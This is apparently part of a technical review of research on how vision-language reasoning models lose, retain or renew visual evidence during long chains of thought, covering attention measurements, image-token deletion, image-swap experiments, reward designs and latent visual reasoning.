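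Over five mathematical benchmarks, the 72B version averaged 43.4%, compared with 40.0% for QVQ and 32.6% for the original Qwen2-VL-72B. Tests on the 7B version separate the parts of the method:

| Version of Qwen2-VL-7B | Average accuracy on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Original model | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the reasoning data only | 38.3% |
| Image repeated during training only | 41.4% |
| Image repeated during use only | 41.0% |
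| Image repeated during both | 43.2% |

Nearly half of the 9.3-point gain came from fine-tuning on QVQ's reasoning, and repeating the image accounts for the other 4.9 points. The repetition seems to help, but it's less clear why. The average without compression was 43.1%, almost the same as with a sixteenth of the tokens. If repeating the image helped by recovering fine details such as small labels, compression should have lowered the average. Either a coarse version of the picture is enough, or part of the gain comes from prompting the model to check its work. Inserting the bridging sentence with a blank image would help distinguish these explanations.

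### Attention to the parts of the picture that matter

Total attention to an image can fall harmlessly if the model only stops attending to the background, so *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) measured attention to the regions that contain the evidence. It used 300 questions from each of MathVista, HallusionBench and MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of expert-level science and engineering questions. Two annotators drew boxes around every region necessary for the answer. The study tested GLM-4.6V-Flash and the 2B and 8B thinking versions of Qwen3-VL.

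Let $B$ be the set of image tokens that overlap the boxes. The attention to the evidence from generated token $t$ is

$$A_t=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l\in\mathcal{L}}\sum_{v\in B}a^{(l)}_{t,v}$$

where $a^{(l)}_{t,v}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to image token $v$ at layer $l$, averaged over heads. $\mathcal{L}$ is a block of six layers in which attention best picked out the annotated regions on a separate set of 100 images. Raghu and Pandev computed $A_t$ at seven points, from the first reasoning token to the last answer token.

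Attention to the evidence fell in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 57% to 91%. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, it dropped from 0.024 to 0.003. The main text gives the smallest fall as 53.3%, apparently because that figure was calculated from rounded values.

Attention fell across the image as a whole, so Raghu and Pandev's figures don't support their claim that the decay is specific to evidence. In the MathVista example, attention to the boxed regions fell by 85.7% and attention to the whole image by 86.8%. In both Qwen models, the share of image attention that went to the boxes rose slightly on average, which means the models didn't become less selective within the image.

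Some of the fall is arithmetic, because attention weights sum to one and each new token takes a share. Suppose a prompt has 500 image tokens and 100 text tokens, and the model spreads its attention evenly. The image gets 83% of the attention at the start and 19% after 2,000 generated tokens, a relative fall of 77%, even though each image token gets as much weight as any other token at both points. Real attention is far from even, but the example shows that the image's share can fall sharply without the model starting to favor text over the image.

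The choice of layers adds some uncertainty. For the Qwen models, the selected block is the first six layers, but Sammani and Deligiannis found that generated tokens in the same model family attend to the image mainly in the middle layers. They also saw attention decline in the middle layers, so the decline is probably general. However, low attention in the first six layers may be a poor guide to what information the model still takes from the image.

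### When low attention predicts errors

Raghu and Pandev also asked whether low attention to the image matters for accuracy. For each response, they calculated the average entropy of the model's predictions ($E$, low when the model is confident), its cumulative attention to the whole image during the reasoning ($V$) and its length ($L$). After standardising the three values, they fitted

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{correct})=\beta_0+\beta_E E+\beta_V V+\beta_{EV}EV+\beta_L L$$

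For a confident response with little attention to the image, $E$ and $V$ are both negative, so their product is positive. A negative $\beta_{EV}$ then makes the predicted accuracy lower than it would be from the two separate terms alone. On MMMU-Pro, $\beta_{EV}$ was −0.41 for GLM and −0.61 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. On MathVista, it was close to zero or slightly positive.

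They attribute the difference to the kind of task. On MathVista, a model can often read a few values from the picture and then calculate, so it no longer needs the image. In their view, a model has to keep using the image for longer on MMMU-Pro. The explanation is plausible, but the coefficient doesn't isolate confident responses with low attention to the image. The product is also positive when the model is uncertain and attends to the image a lot, so a negative coefficient lowers the predicted accuracy of those responses too.

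Direct counts suggest the same, but the samples are tiny. Among confident responses with little attention to the image, 20–40% were wrong on MMMU-Pro and none were wrong on MathVista. Each group contained only about two to eight questions, so the MMMU-Pro rates come from one or two wrong answers per model.

A practical test gives somewhat better evidence. Raghu and Pandev built a monitor that rates the reliability of answers from their entropy and accepts the top 90%. They then had it reject the accepted answers with the least attention to the image, about 5%, and accept others in their place. On MMMU-Pro, this reduced the error rate among accepted answers by 1.9 percentage points for GLM and 0.7 for Qwen3-VL-2B. On MathVista, it raised the error rate by 1.2 to 1.9 points in all three models. Low attention therefore predicted errors on MMMU-Pro but correct answers on MathVista. Rejecting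 low-attention answers helped in only 6 of the 18 combinations of model, training set and test set. Raghu and Pandev acknowledge that these are correlations, since they never changed what the models could attend to.

### Deleting image tokens during generation

Sammani and Deligiannis deleted all image entries from the cache after 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens. They tested eight open models: four sizes of Qwen3-VL, three of InternVL-3.5, and Molmo2-8B. The remaining tokens kept their original positions. Unlike in the QVQ experiment, the cached states of the question and the earlier reasoning were also left unchanged, so they still contained any visual information they had absorbed.

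Before deleting anything, they measured attention. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens in every model and then fell, while attention to the generated text rose. Deletion had the largest effect in the same early period. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the 32 combinations of model and image benchmark. LogicVista is a benchmark of visual logic puzzles.

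| Model and benchmark | Image kept | Deleted after 50 | After 100 | After 200 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, WeMath | 68.85 | 60.23 | 64.89 | 67.99 | 68.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, WeMath | 74.31 | 67.64 | 70.29 | 73.62 | 73.91 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, LogicVista | 33.71 | 24.11 | 30.13 | 32.14 | 33.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, LogicVista | 51.56 | 27.90 | 35.49 | 45.98 | 47.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, HallusionBench | 74.55 | 72.66 | 74.66 | 74.24 | 74.55 |

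For Qwen3-VL-4B on WeMath, the loss shrinks from 8.6 points to 4.0, 0.9 and 0.5 as deletion happens later. Most other combinations follow this pattern, and Sammani and Deligiannis recommend 200 tokens as a general compromise between accuracy and memory. The loss from early deletion depends heavily on the kind of question. Averaged over the eight models, deletion after 50 tokens lowered scores by 12.3 points on LogicVista, 6.7 on WeMath, 3.2 on MMStar and 0.9 on HallusionBench.

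Qwen3-VL-32B on LogicVista is the clear exception. It lost nearly half of its correct answers when the image was deleted after 50 tokens, and it still lost 4.0 points when the image was deleted after 300.

The early losses also show a limit to how much question tokens absorb from the image before the model starts writing. In LLaVA-1.5, the image influenced short answers almost entirely through the question tokens. Here, the question tokens and 50 reasoning tokens had all had access to the image, and their states remained in the cache, yet the 32B model still lost 23.7 points on LogicVista. For puzzles like these, the model evidently needs to go back to the image for details it had not absorbed earlier.

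The video results are mixed, although the paper's summary describes deletion after 50 tokens as harmless. On MVBench, the 2B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL gained slightly, but the 4B version lost 4.0 points and the 32B version lost 5.5.

### Deleting image tokens from the last layers

In another experiment, Sammani and Deligiannis removed the image tokens from the last 5, 10 or 15 layers from prompt processing onward, so the question tokens also lost access to them in those layers. Removing them from the last five layers made little difference in most cases. For Qwen3-VL-4B, which has 36 layers, accuracy on WeMath was 68.3% with the image tokens removed from the last five layers, 64.4% with them removed from the last ten and 46.8% with them removed from the last fifteen.

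Qwen3-VL-32B had a sharper threshold. Its WeMath accuracy stayed at the normal 74.3% without access to the image tokens in its last ten layers, but fell to 53.9% without access in the last fifteen. Those fifteen layers are less than a quarter of its depth. The model must therefore take in much visual information in the five layers before the last ten, unless the sudden change in the attention pattern itself caused part of the drop. As with generation time, the image tokens matter little after a certain point, but that point comes later than the paper's term for the important layers, "intermediate", might suggest.

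### Why late deletion looks harmless

A response that ends after 150 tokens can't be affected by a deletion planned for token 200, but its answer still counts in the average. The more responses end early, the closer the average gets to normal accuracy, whatever the deletion does to the rest.

The paper roughly measures how often this happens by averaging the share of prompt tokens that each deletion removed, counting the share as zero for any response that ended before the deletion or ran longer than the same response with the image. For Qwen3-VL-4B on HallusionBench, where responses average 109 tokens, this average falls from 54.3% at token 50 to 0.6% at token 300. Accuracy at token 300 equals normal accuracy because the software deleted almost nothing.

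On WeMath, the figure for the same model falls from 31.3% to 7.2%. If images take up a similar share of the prompt throughout, only about a quarter as many responses were counted at token 300 as at token 50. If a quarter of all responses were still running at token 300, a loss of 0.46 points over all responses would mean a loss of 1.8 points among those that lost the image. The actual loss could be higher, because responses that ran longer than normal count as zero.

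The exception on LogicVista fits this account. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figure falls only from 41.9% to 28.2%, so many responses were still running when the image was deleted, and the loss was still visible. Yet Qwen3-VL-2B had a similar figure, 26.5%, and lost only 0.2 points, so long responses alone don't guarantee a loss. Perhaps it would have got most of its longest responses wrong anyway, since it solved only a third of the puzzles with the image. A better test would include only the responses that were still running and compare each with a response to the same puzzle that kept the image.

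Even if performance did not drop at all in such a test, this would show only that the model no longer needed direct access to the image tokens, because the question and reasoning tokens still carry visual content.

### What the text already supplies

As described earlier, Qwen2.5-VL-32B didn't need the image while writing a direct answer to a counting question, if the question tokens could attend to it. Osaka and colleagues then asked the same model to reason in up to 120 words before answering. On 50 artificial scenes of coloured shapes, blocking the response's attention to the image from the start lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 percentage points, depending on the software settings. The loss was about a third smaller when the block began after 32 tokens, and it was small after 64. On photographs from TallyQA, the loss had faded by token 32. To find out what determines this need for the image,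 Osaka and colleagues controlled which facts the text contained.

The instruction to reason doesn't explain the loss, because blocking the image had no effect when Osaka and colleagues kept the instruction but forced the model to answer immediately. On TallyQA, reasoning didn't improve accuracy, and once the image was blocked, reasoned answers were less accurate than direct ones. The states at the question tokens had been enough for a direct answer, but the model depended on the image again when it wrote out its reasoning.

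Next, they added text to the prompt. A list of every object's colour, shape and location, without the count, removed the loss at every cutoff. The same list without the colours did not, and neither did unrelated text of the same length. The model no longer needed the image when the text supplied the attributes the question asked about.

A correct earlier answer isn't enough for the model to do without the image. In another version of the task, the model first had to find the quadrant that contained a particular object, such as the only red triangle, and then count the blue objects in that quadrant. Osaka and colleagues supplied the first reply themselves. If it gave only the quadrant, the model still needed the image for the count. If the reply also listed the objects with their colours, blocking the image had almost no effect. Blocking it still impaired the count when a reply of the same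 length listed only the objects' shapes.

The same thing happened with text the model wrote itself. In each response to the follow-up question, Osaka and colleagues located the token where the model first named the colour of another object in the quadrant, and the point where it had stated enough to determine the count. Blocking just before the first point lowered the score by 16.7 points, while blocking after the second had no effect on average. Swapping in the image states of a recoloured scene also changed the answers at the earlier point but not at the later one.

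The zero comes from 85 responses, so even if no answer changed, the true rate of change could be as high as about 4%. Responses at the later point were also longer and closer to an answer, so the model may already have settled on a count before it wrote down the colours. But elapsed tokens alone don't explain the pattern. At token 64, the responses that had already stated the necessary colours kept all 42 of their correct answers under blocking, while those that had stated nothing useful went from 27 correct to 23.

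### What earlier access leaves behind

The model retains more than the words it has written. Osaka and colleagues fed the first 64 tokens of each response back to the model, with the question tokens either able or unable to attend to the image. For responses that the model had begun with full access to the image, blocking the image from token 65 onwards lowered accuracy from 87% to 81% when the question tokens could attend to it, and from 80% to 66% when they could not.

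The words were the same in both conditions, so the 8-point difference in the loss must come from the hidden states or from what the model wrote next. The confidence interval runs from 1 to 15 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. With beginnings written while the question tokens had no access, the difference was 20 points, but accuracy in the worst condition was 33%, about what the model would get by always giving the same count.

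How much image information the question tokens absorb also depends on the task. On GQA questions about the colour of one object in a photograph, blocking the response from the image had little effect if the question tokens had access to it, even without a description. One colour may be easy to absorb while the model processes the question. Counting several objects in a quadrant requires more information, and in the artificial scenes the model still needed access to the image while responding.

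When the model lacked the information, its text rarely showed this. When the question tokens had no access to the image and the model's own access was blocked from token 64, it got 67 of 100 answers wrong. In 43 of those, it wrote that the quadrant contained only the object from the first question. The model can therefore continue a fluent chain of thought after it has lost the evidence, replacing that evidence with an invented statement.

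Most of these results come from one model. Another model, InternVL3-14B, also needed the image while reasoning but not when answering directly, and a reply that listed the colours protected it too. But in follow-up counting, the choice of description made little difference, and earlier access to the image helped only when the block began with the first token. Osaka and colleagues didn't establish the result with identical beginnings for InternVL3-14B.

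### Lost or already written down?

A fall in attention to the image is harmless if the text or its hidden states already contain everything the remaining steps need. The model loses evidence if a later step depends on a detail that it missed or misread. Whether the fall does harm can therefore change from one question to the next. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (2026), which studies conversations about an image, gives the example of a clock in the picture. If nobody has mentioned the time it shows and the software has deleted the clock's image tokens, the model can't answer when the user asks for the time two turns later.

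Within one chain of thought, a model may need the image for some steps and not for others. It may be able to calculate the third side of a triangle from lengths it has already written down. But if the next step is to decide whether point D lies inside the triangle, and no earlier token contains D's position, the model has to attend to the diagram again. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to work out what the remaining steps require, check whether the text already states it, and block the model's access to the image at that point.

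Copying into text can also fail in ways that blocking doesn't reveal. If the model wrote 5 instead of 6, it may keep using the 5 whether or not the image remains available. *MM-OPD* (2026) also describes cases where a model correctly perceives and writes down the relevant detail, but then gives more attention to a distracting statement and reasons from that. Removing the image after either mistake might not change the answer. With an average loss of zero, the response would then be counted as one where the model no longer needed the image.

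## Can visual evidence be renewed partway through reasoning?

If a model misreads a length early in its chain of thought, it can correct the mistake only by reading the diagram again and relying on the diagram over its own earlier text. Reasoning models often write phrases such as "Wait, let me check the figure again". *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the picture just before such a phrase to test whether a second reading follows.

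### Swapping the image

The team built 800 pairs of images from four benchmarks of mathematical and expert-level questions. Both images in a pair fit the same question but differ in a detail that changes the answer, such as an angle of 60 degrees in one and 50 in the other. Five volunteers each examined 50 pairs and found the relevant difference every time.

The model first reasons about one image and answers. The software then replaces that image with its partner, keeps the question and the reasoning, and adds the sentence about checking the figure. The model continues from there, and its final answer counts as correct only if it fits the new image.

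The software processes the whole prompt again after the swap, so the question tokens and the old reasoning tokens can all attend to the new image. Only the words of the reasoning come from the old image, so leftover hidden states can't explain a failure in this test. If the model repeats its old answer, it has followed the old reasoning text rather than the new image.

The largest model tested, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, scored 88.8% with none of the old reasoning in the prompt and 34.1% with all of it. Averaged over the four benchmarks, it scored 67.5% with the first quarter of the reasoning and about 41% with three quarters. The paper's other tables give 88.8% as the accuracy on the original images and 84.4% on the new ones, so the old reasoning probably lowered accuracy by about 50 points instead of 55.

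The suppression reversed when the request came from the user. In this condition, the software closed the model's first response and added a new user message, "Check the image again and re-examine." The table gives accuracy on the new images in per cent:

| Qwen3-VL model | New image, no old reasoning | Old reasoning, model's own phrase | Old reasoning, user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 67.5 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
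| 8B Thinking | 75.8 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| 235B Instruct | 82.8 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| 235B Thinking | 84.4 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The thinking versions, which are trained to produce long chains of thought, lost more than the instruct versions after their own phrase, but also recovered more after the user's request. The same models could evidently read the new image, but they rarely used it after their own phrase.

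Shi and colleagues tried several versions of the interruption. An empty user message barely helped the 235B thinking model, which scored 37.9%. Its accuracy rose to 47.8% when they inserted an alarming message about an "image hash mismatch", with a demand for an inspection, into the model's own response. A string of random characters reduced accuracy to zero. So neither a new user turn nor the meaning of the request was enough alone.

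The failure also occurs without the artificial standard phrase. When the team swapped the pictures at places where the 235B thinking model had itself written something like "wait", accuracy was 35.3%. The failure persists even when the two pictures are unrelated. The model then acknowledged the change only 35.6% of the time after its own phrase, compared with 98.3% after the user's request.

Swapping images exaggerates how often this matters in normal use, where the picture rarely changes and earlier reasoning about it is usually a reasonable basis for the next step. But after a swap, the old reasoning acts as a misreading would, and the phrase seldom led the model to correct it.

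### How much more attention did the request produce?

The study measured accuracy and attention, not changes in hidden states. For each of four layers, Shi and colleagues summed the attention weights from a generated token to all image tokens and averaged over heads. They compared the 100 tokens before the intervention with the 100 after it, in 100 sampled cases. The values exceed 1, so they are presumably percentages. For the 235B thinking model:

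| Layer | Before own phrase | After own phrase | Before user's request | After user's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 0.50 | 2.49 |
| 55 | 1.35 | 2.41 | 0.65 | 2.85 |
| 56 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.28 |
| 57 | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 1.21 |

Shi and colleagues emphasise that attention to the image increased about twice as much after the user's request as after the model's own phrase. Much of that difference comes from a lower starting point before the request. The model's phrase raised attention by roughly half to four fifths, and the level reached after the request was at most 29% higher, with almost no difference at layer 57. Accuracy differed by 51 points, so where the attention went and how the later layers used it probably matter more than the total.

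The two "before" columns are also far apart for the thinking models, which raises a question about the comparison. They should match if the preceding text and the sampled cases were the same, because attention at earlier tokens in a causal model can't depend on a later message. Shi and colleagues describe the earlier reasoning as identical in both conditions. But if starting a new turn removed some of it, as certain chat formats do, the model would have had less earlier text to attend to, which would explain part of the recovery.

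A direct intervention gives better evidence that attention matters. Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on image tokens in all layers and heads while the model continued after its own phrase. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8% for the 8B thinking model and from 46.6% to 54.5% for the 8B instruct model. For the thinking model, this recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to the old reasoning.

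### Showing the image again

Take-along Visual Conditioning inserts the image a second time. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* tested a similar method without additional training, called visual replay, which puts the image back into the context at four roughly even intervals during the reasoning. It also tested a focus prompt, which only prompts the model to look by inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" at similar intervals.

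A pattern in existing reasoning models motivated the study. When the researchers cut the reasoning short at successive points and asked for an answer, accuracy first rose, then levelled off or declined. On MMStar and HallusionBench, it ended more than two percentage points below its peak. Misread visual details accounted for 55% of the errors of one model, Vision-R1, but the model had answered most of these questions correctly at some earlier cutoff. That count is generous, because a model with several chances at a multiple-choice question will sometimes guess correctly.

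Both remedies helped a little. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over WeMath, Geometry3K, MMStar and HallusionBench, with the first column calculated from the study's separate results for the unmodified models:

| Model | No remedy | Focus prompt | Visual replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 49.1 | 49.7 | 50.6 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 50.4 | 51.0 | 51.7 |

The phrase alone added about 0.6 points in each model, and showing the image added 1.3–1.5. Unlike a phrase, visual replay adds new copies of the image, whose hidden states can depend on the reasoning so far. This could make a relevant detail easier to extract, but the study didn't examine those states.

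It measured accuracy and attention, but the attention curves come from one randomly selected problem. They rise sharply after both kinds of insertion. For visual replay, the rise is partly due to each copy adding more image tokens that can receive attention. Still, the results show that attention can rise sharply while accuracy improves only slightly.

### Rewarding the model for keeping track of the image

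The same study introduced a training method, Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO), that needs no interruptions after training. GPT-5 first writes true and false claims about each training image, without seeing the question. During reinforcement learning, the software interrupts the model's chain of thought at 20 random points and has the model judge whether one of these claims is true. Because the claims are unrelated to the question, the reasoning text should seldom reveal whether they are true.

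Let $s_k$ be 1 if the model judges the claim at point $a_k$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $T$ be the length of the response. The perception reward is a weighted average:

$$R_{\text{perc}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=\exp\left(1.5\,\frac{a_k}{T}\right)$$

Later points get more weight, and the last 30% of the response carries nearly half of the total. A tenth of this reward is added to the rewards for a correct answer and the right format, but only if the final answer is correct. Without that condition, the model could earn the perception reward by writing very short reasoning.

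The resulting 7B model averaged 51.1% on six mathematical benchmarks and 63.1% on four general ones, compared with 49.1% and 59.9% for Vision-R1. Because these models differ in more than the perception reward, a fairer comparison varies only the number of claims per response in training. Accuracy rose quickly as that number increased from zero and levelled off at around 20.

VAPO therefore seems to improve accuracy, but its reward tests whether the model can use the image to answer a separate question about it. In the image-swap experiment, models answered such questions well but still failed to use the image in their own reasoning. On one selected problem, VAPO's attention to the image also declined more slowly than the baseline's. The study didn't track hidden states to see whether later reasoning tokens contained more visual information.

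Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, raise a similar objection to inserted claims and reward properties of the original chain of thought instead. They annotated 38,657 training problems with visual keywords and with boxes around the regions that matter for the answer. Three rewards then join the one for a correct answer:

- The vocabulary reward is higher when the response mentions more of the keywords and mentions them late.
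- The memory reward is $1+\mu_{\text{end}}-\mu_{\text{start}}$, where $\mu_{\text{start}}$ and $\mu_{\text{end}}$ are the average attention to the image in the first and last parts of the response.
- The region reward is the share of image attention that falls inside the boxes, with more weight on later tokens.

A model could earn the first two without reading the image again. It can repeat a keyword it wrote earlier, and it can raise the memory reward by attending to the image less at the start. The attention rewards also use only the final layer. In Qwen3-VL, removing the image tokens from the last five layers made little difference in most cases, so attention there may have little to do with what the model uses. (*Remember-R1* trains the older Qwen2.5-VL.)

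An ablation on the 3B model separates the effect of these rewards from ordinary reinforcement learning. The averages over seven benchmarks, calculated from the scores in the paper, are:

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 52.4 |
| Trained on correct answers only | 54.8 |
| All rewards | 57.6 |
| Without the vocabulary reward | 55.9 |
| Without the memory reward | 56.5 |
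| Without the region reward | 55.5 |

Just under half of the 5.2-point gain came from training on correct answers. The region reward contributed the most of the three, and the memory reward, which targets the decline in attention most directly, contributed the least. This suggests that attending to the right part of the image matters more than keeping total attention to the image high.

Chen and colleagues also report that attention to the image declines more slowly in the trained model. The training rewarded this slower decline, so it doesn't independently show that the model retained more visual evidence. As with VAPO, the evaluation covers accuracy and attention but not hidden states.

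### Reinforcing visual information at chosen layers

A different approach schedules the reinforcement across depth. Ye, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *The Ebb and Flow of Multimodal Focus*, compared two kinds of attention at each layer $l$ of ten open models. $M^{(l)}_{I\to I}$ is the attention that image tokens pay to one another, and $M^{(l)}_{A\to Q}$ is the attention that answer tokens pay to the question. They scaled each to run from 0 to 1 across the layers and took the difference:

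$$R^{(l)}=\overline{M}^{(l)}_{I\to I}-\overline{M}^{(l)}_{A\to Q}$$

The visual relay window is a run of middle layers around the peak of $R^{(l)}$. The search for the peak covers only the layers between 20% and 80% of the model's depth, so the method finds a peak there for every response. Ye and colleagues found that the window tended to be wider and end later for questions about fine detail than for questions that require high-level reasoning. In a causal model that receives the image first, the question can't affect attention among the image tokens, so the differences between tasks must come from the images themselves or from the answer tokens' attention to the question.

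Their method, TRACE, trains a small network to predict the window and adjusts attention in two stages. While the model processes the prompt, TRACE strengthens or weakens attention among the image tokens most relevant to the question. This lets the question influence the image-token states, which the causal mask normally prevents. During generation, TRACE adds weight to the same image tokens in the layers after the window, with more weight when the model is uncertain.

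TRACE raised accuracy by an average of 2.98 points across four models and seven benchmarks. A comparison with best-of-10 sampling, which spends extra computation on more responses without changing how the model uses the image, shows where the gain is likely to be visual. These are average changes over the four models, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Best-of-10 sampling | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
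| MathVista | +3.7 | +3.1 |
| HallusionBench | −0.5 | +5.5 |

On MathVista, extra sampling did at least as well as TRACE. On HallusionBench, which includes misleading images, TRACE helped but extra sampling didn't. Some of TRACE's advantage could come from its training on 20,000 examples, since sampling involves no training. A generic trained controller raised Qwen3-VL-4B's average on four benchmarks from 74.6% to 75.9%, while TRACE raised it to 78.2%, so training alone probably accounts for only part of the gain.

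Ye and colleagues also intervened on hidden states. They sampled several answers to the same question about the same image and paired answers the image supported with answers it did not. From the point where the two answers in a pair diverged, they replaced the image-token states of the unsupported answer with those of the supported one. Doing this in the layers of the relay window turned 41.4% of the unsupported answers into supported ones, compared with 8.7% in the layers before the window and 11.2% in the layers after it.

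This result is hard to reconcile with the architecture. Both runs have the same image and prompt, and a causal model's image-token states don't depend on what it generates, so the replacement states should be identical to the originals and change nothing. Random sampling could turn some unsupported answers into supported ones, but sampling alone would not make this happen more often when the relay window is patched. The patching result is therefore poor evidence that models assemble visual evidence in that window.

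TRACE also renews the evidence only in a limited sense, because it selects the relevant image tokens while processing the prompt and keeps that selection for the whole response. If the position of point D turns out to matter halfway through the reasoning, TRACE will still emphasise the tokens it selected for the original question.

### Continuous vectors as visual steps

When a model writes "D lies near the left edge", it reduces a diagram to a few words. Some models instead insert latent tokens, continuous vectors meant to represent an intermediate image. In latent visual reasoning, the model produces a special marker and then uses each last-layer hidden state as the next input, in place of the vector for a chosen word. It returns to text after a fixed number of steps, often 6 to 12.

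Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four such models: LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn. In the first stage of training, each learns to reproduce target vectors computed from a helper image, which is usually a crop of the relevant part of the picture. The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},z,x)+\gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(\hat z_k,z_k^{*})$$

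The first part rewards predicting the text $y$ from the input $x$ and the latent tokens $z$. The second penalises the distance $\ell$ between each of the $K$ predicted latents $\hat z_k$ and its target $z_k^{*}$, weighted by $\gamma$. Nothing in this loss requires the text to depend on the latents. If the model can predict the answer from the original image, it can learn to match the targets without using the latents to answer.

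To find out whether this had happened, Viveiros and colleagues replaced the latents while the models were running. They tried zeros, random noise and latents computed from an unrelated image, and they also tried skipping the latent steps. On BLINK and V*, two benchmarks of visual perception and search, at least one replacement for every model kept accuracy within two points of normal. LVR scored 68% on BLINK with its own latents and 76% with zeros.

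Some replacements did lower accuracy. On VisCoT, a set of questions with annotated image regions, the version of Monet from before reinforcement learning fell from 76% to 41% when its latents were replaced with zeros, but scored 75% with latents from an unrelated image. The drop with zeros therefore seems to come from an input unlike anything in training, not from lost visual information. In each of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, at least one replacement was not significantly worse than the model's own latents.

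To test whether poor latents explained this result, Viveiros and colleagues gave the models the correct target vectors on VisCoT. Accuracy changed by 0 to 4 points compared with the models' own latents, so even accurate latents made little difference.

Attention to the latents was again a poor indicator of how useful they were. LanteRn's later reasoning tokens directed 0.46% of their attention to the model's own latents and 2.23% to zeros that replaced them, although the zeros contained no visual information.

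### When models did rely on latent tokens

The bypass likely occurs because a crop adds no information to an image the model already has. To test this, Viveiros and colleagues retrained LanteRn on three kinds of data. The first used ordinary crops. In the second, they masked the relevant region of the input image, so that only the latents contained it. The third was a diagnostic set of rotation puzzles with Tetris-like shapes. Each puzzle shows a shape before and after a rotation, and the model must choose which of four options shows another shape rotated the same way. A helper image demonstrates the rotation.

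They also trained a version with pause tokens, which take up the same number of steps but contain no visual information. Accuracy is in per cent, and the study doesn't give results with the model's own latents for the first two sets:

| Content of the latent positions | Ordinary crops | Relevant region masked | Rotation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct target vectors | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| Model's own latents | – | – | 33 |
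| Latents from an unrelated image | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |
| Pause tokens, trained separately | 79 | 59 | 34 |

With ordinary crops, the helper image helped no more than the pause tokens did. But accuracy depended heavily on the latents when they contained something the model couldn't easily get from the input, so the architecture can use visual content in latent tokens.

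On the rotation puzzles, however, the model relied on vectors the researchers supplied. With its own latents it scored 33%, no better than with pause tokens and not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The helper images appear to show the third shape already rotated. If so, the supplied vectors contain most of the solution. The model's 86% score with those vectors shows that it could match one to an option, but it couldn't produce such a vector itself.

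### Collapsed latents and detached trajectories

Viveiros and colleagues then compared the latent vectors directly. This is one of the few studies of renewal to measure hidden states. On VisCoT, the predicted latents for different questions had average cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.98. The targets varied more in three of the four model families, with averages of 0.22 to 0.60. In the fourth, Monet, the targets were more alike (0.96) than the predictions (0.91).

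They also ranked the targets for 300 questions by their similarity to each predicted latent. The correct target was among the top ten in at most 10% of cases, compared with 3.3% by chance. Within a response, consecutive latents became more alike as generation continued. Errors in early latents seem to contribute to later errors, because supplying LVR with the correct vectors for the first few steps brought its next predictions closer to their targets.

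High cosine similarity alone doesn't prove that latents are uninformative, but the rotation puzzles suggest that LanteRn's latents are. The retrained model could use informative latents, but its own latents gave it no advantage over pause tokens.

Cui, Long and colleagues (*Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize*, 2026) traced the last-layer hidden states of LVR and Monet from the latent steps to the answer. They projected these states, the original base model's states and the vocabulary's word vectors onto the two directions of greatest variance. The latent states lay apart from the base model's and followed similar paths across questions. Paths that led to correct answers tended to stay connected to the region containing the base model's states and word vectors, while failed paths more often remained in the separate latent region.

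Cui and colleagues conclude that the latents have drifted too far from the states the model learned to use in pretraining. The similarity of the paths is consistent with the collapse that Viveiros and colleagues measured, but the separation is harder to interpret, because the original image tokens often don't resemble words either. Two directions can also omit most of the differences between the states. Harder questions might produce both unusual paths and wrong answers, without one causing the other.

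Their own method trains latents to identify a region's location and description. During part of training, it also blocks attention so that the evidence has to pass through the latents, which removes the shortcut that the ordinary loss leaves open. In use, however, the model regains full attention to the image and could bypass the latents again, so the method needs the same dummy-token test.

### Separating a second reading from extra computation

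A second reading of the image should add something that the text doesn't already contain. Suppose a model has written down two sides of a triangle but not the position of point D, and the software then shows the diagram again. If the model answers correctly about D, it could have used the second copy. The interruption could also have prompted it to use the original copy, or it could have used the extra steps to calculate the answer.

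Changing only the second copy of the image would help separate these explanations. If D lies inside the triangle in the first copy and outside it in the second, an answer that matches the second copy must depend on it. Keeping the text the same but replacing the second copy with a blank image of equal size would show how much of the effect comes from the interruption and the extra positions. A third run with only the phrase "let me look again" and no second image would show what the wording contributes.

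Comparing hidden states could then show where the new evidence enters. With the later text held fixed, any difference between the runs with D inside and outside comes from the second copy. A probe could test whether D's new position can be read from the states at the following reasoning tokens, and patching those states into the other run could test whether they change the answer. If the difference never appears outside the image tokens, the model has not used the second copy.

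This test is informative only when the text doesn't already give D's correct position. If the text gives a wrong position, the model's answer has to follow either its own text or the image, as in the swap experiment.

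## What shifts when the reasoning contradicts the image?

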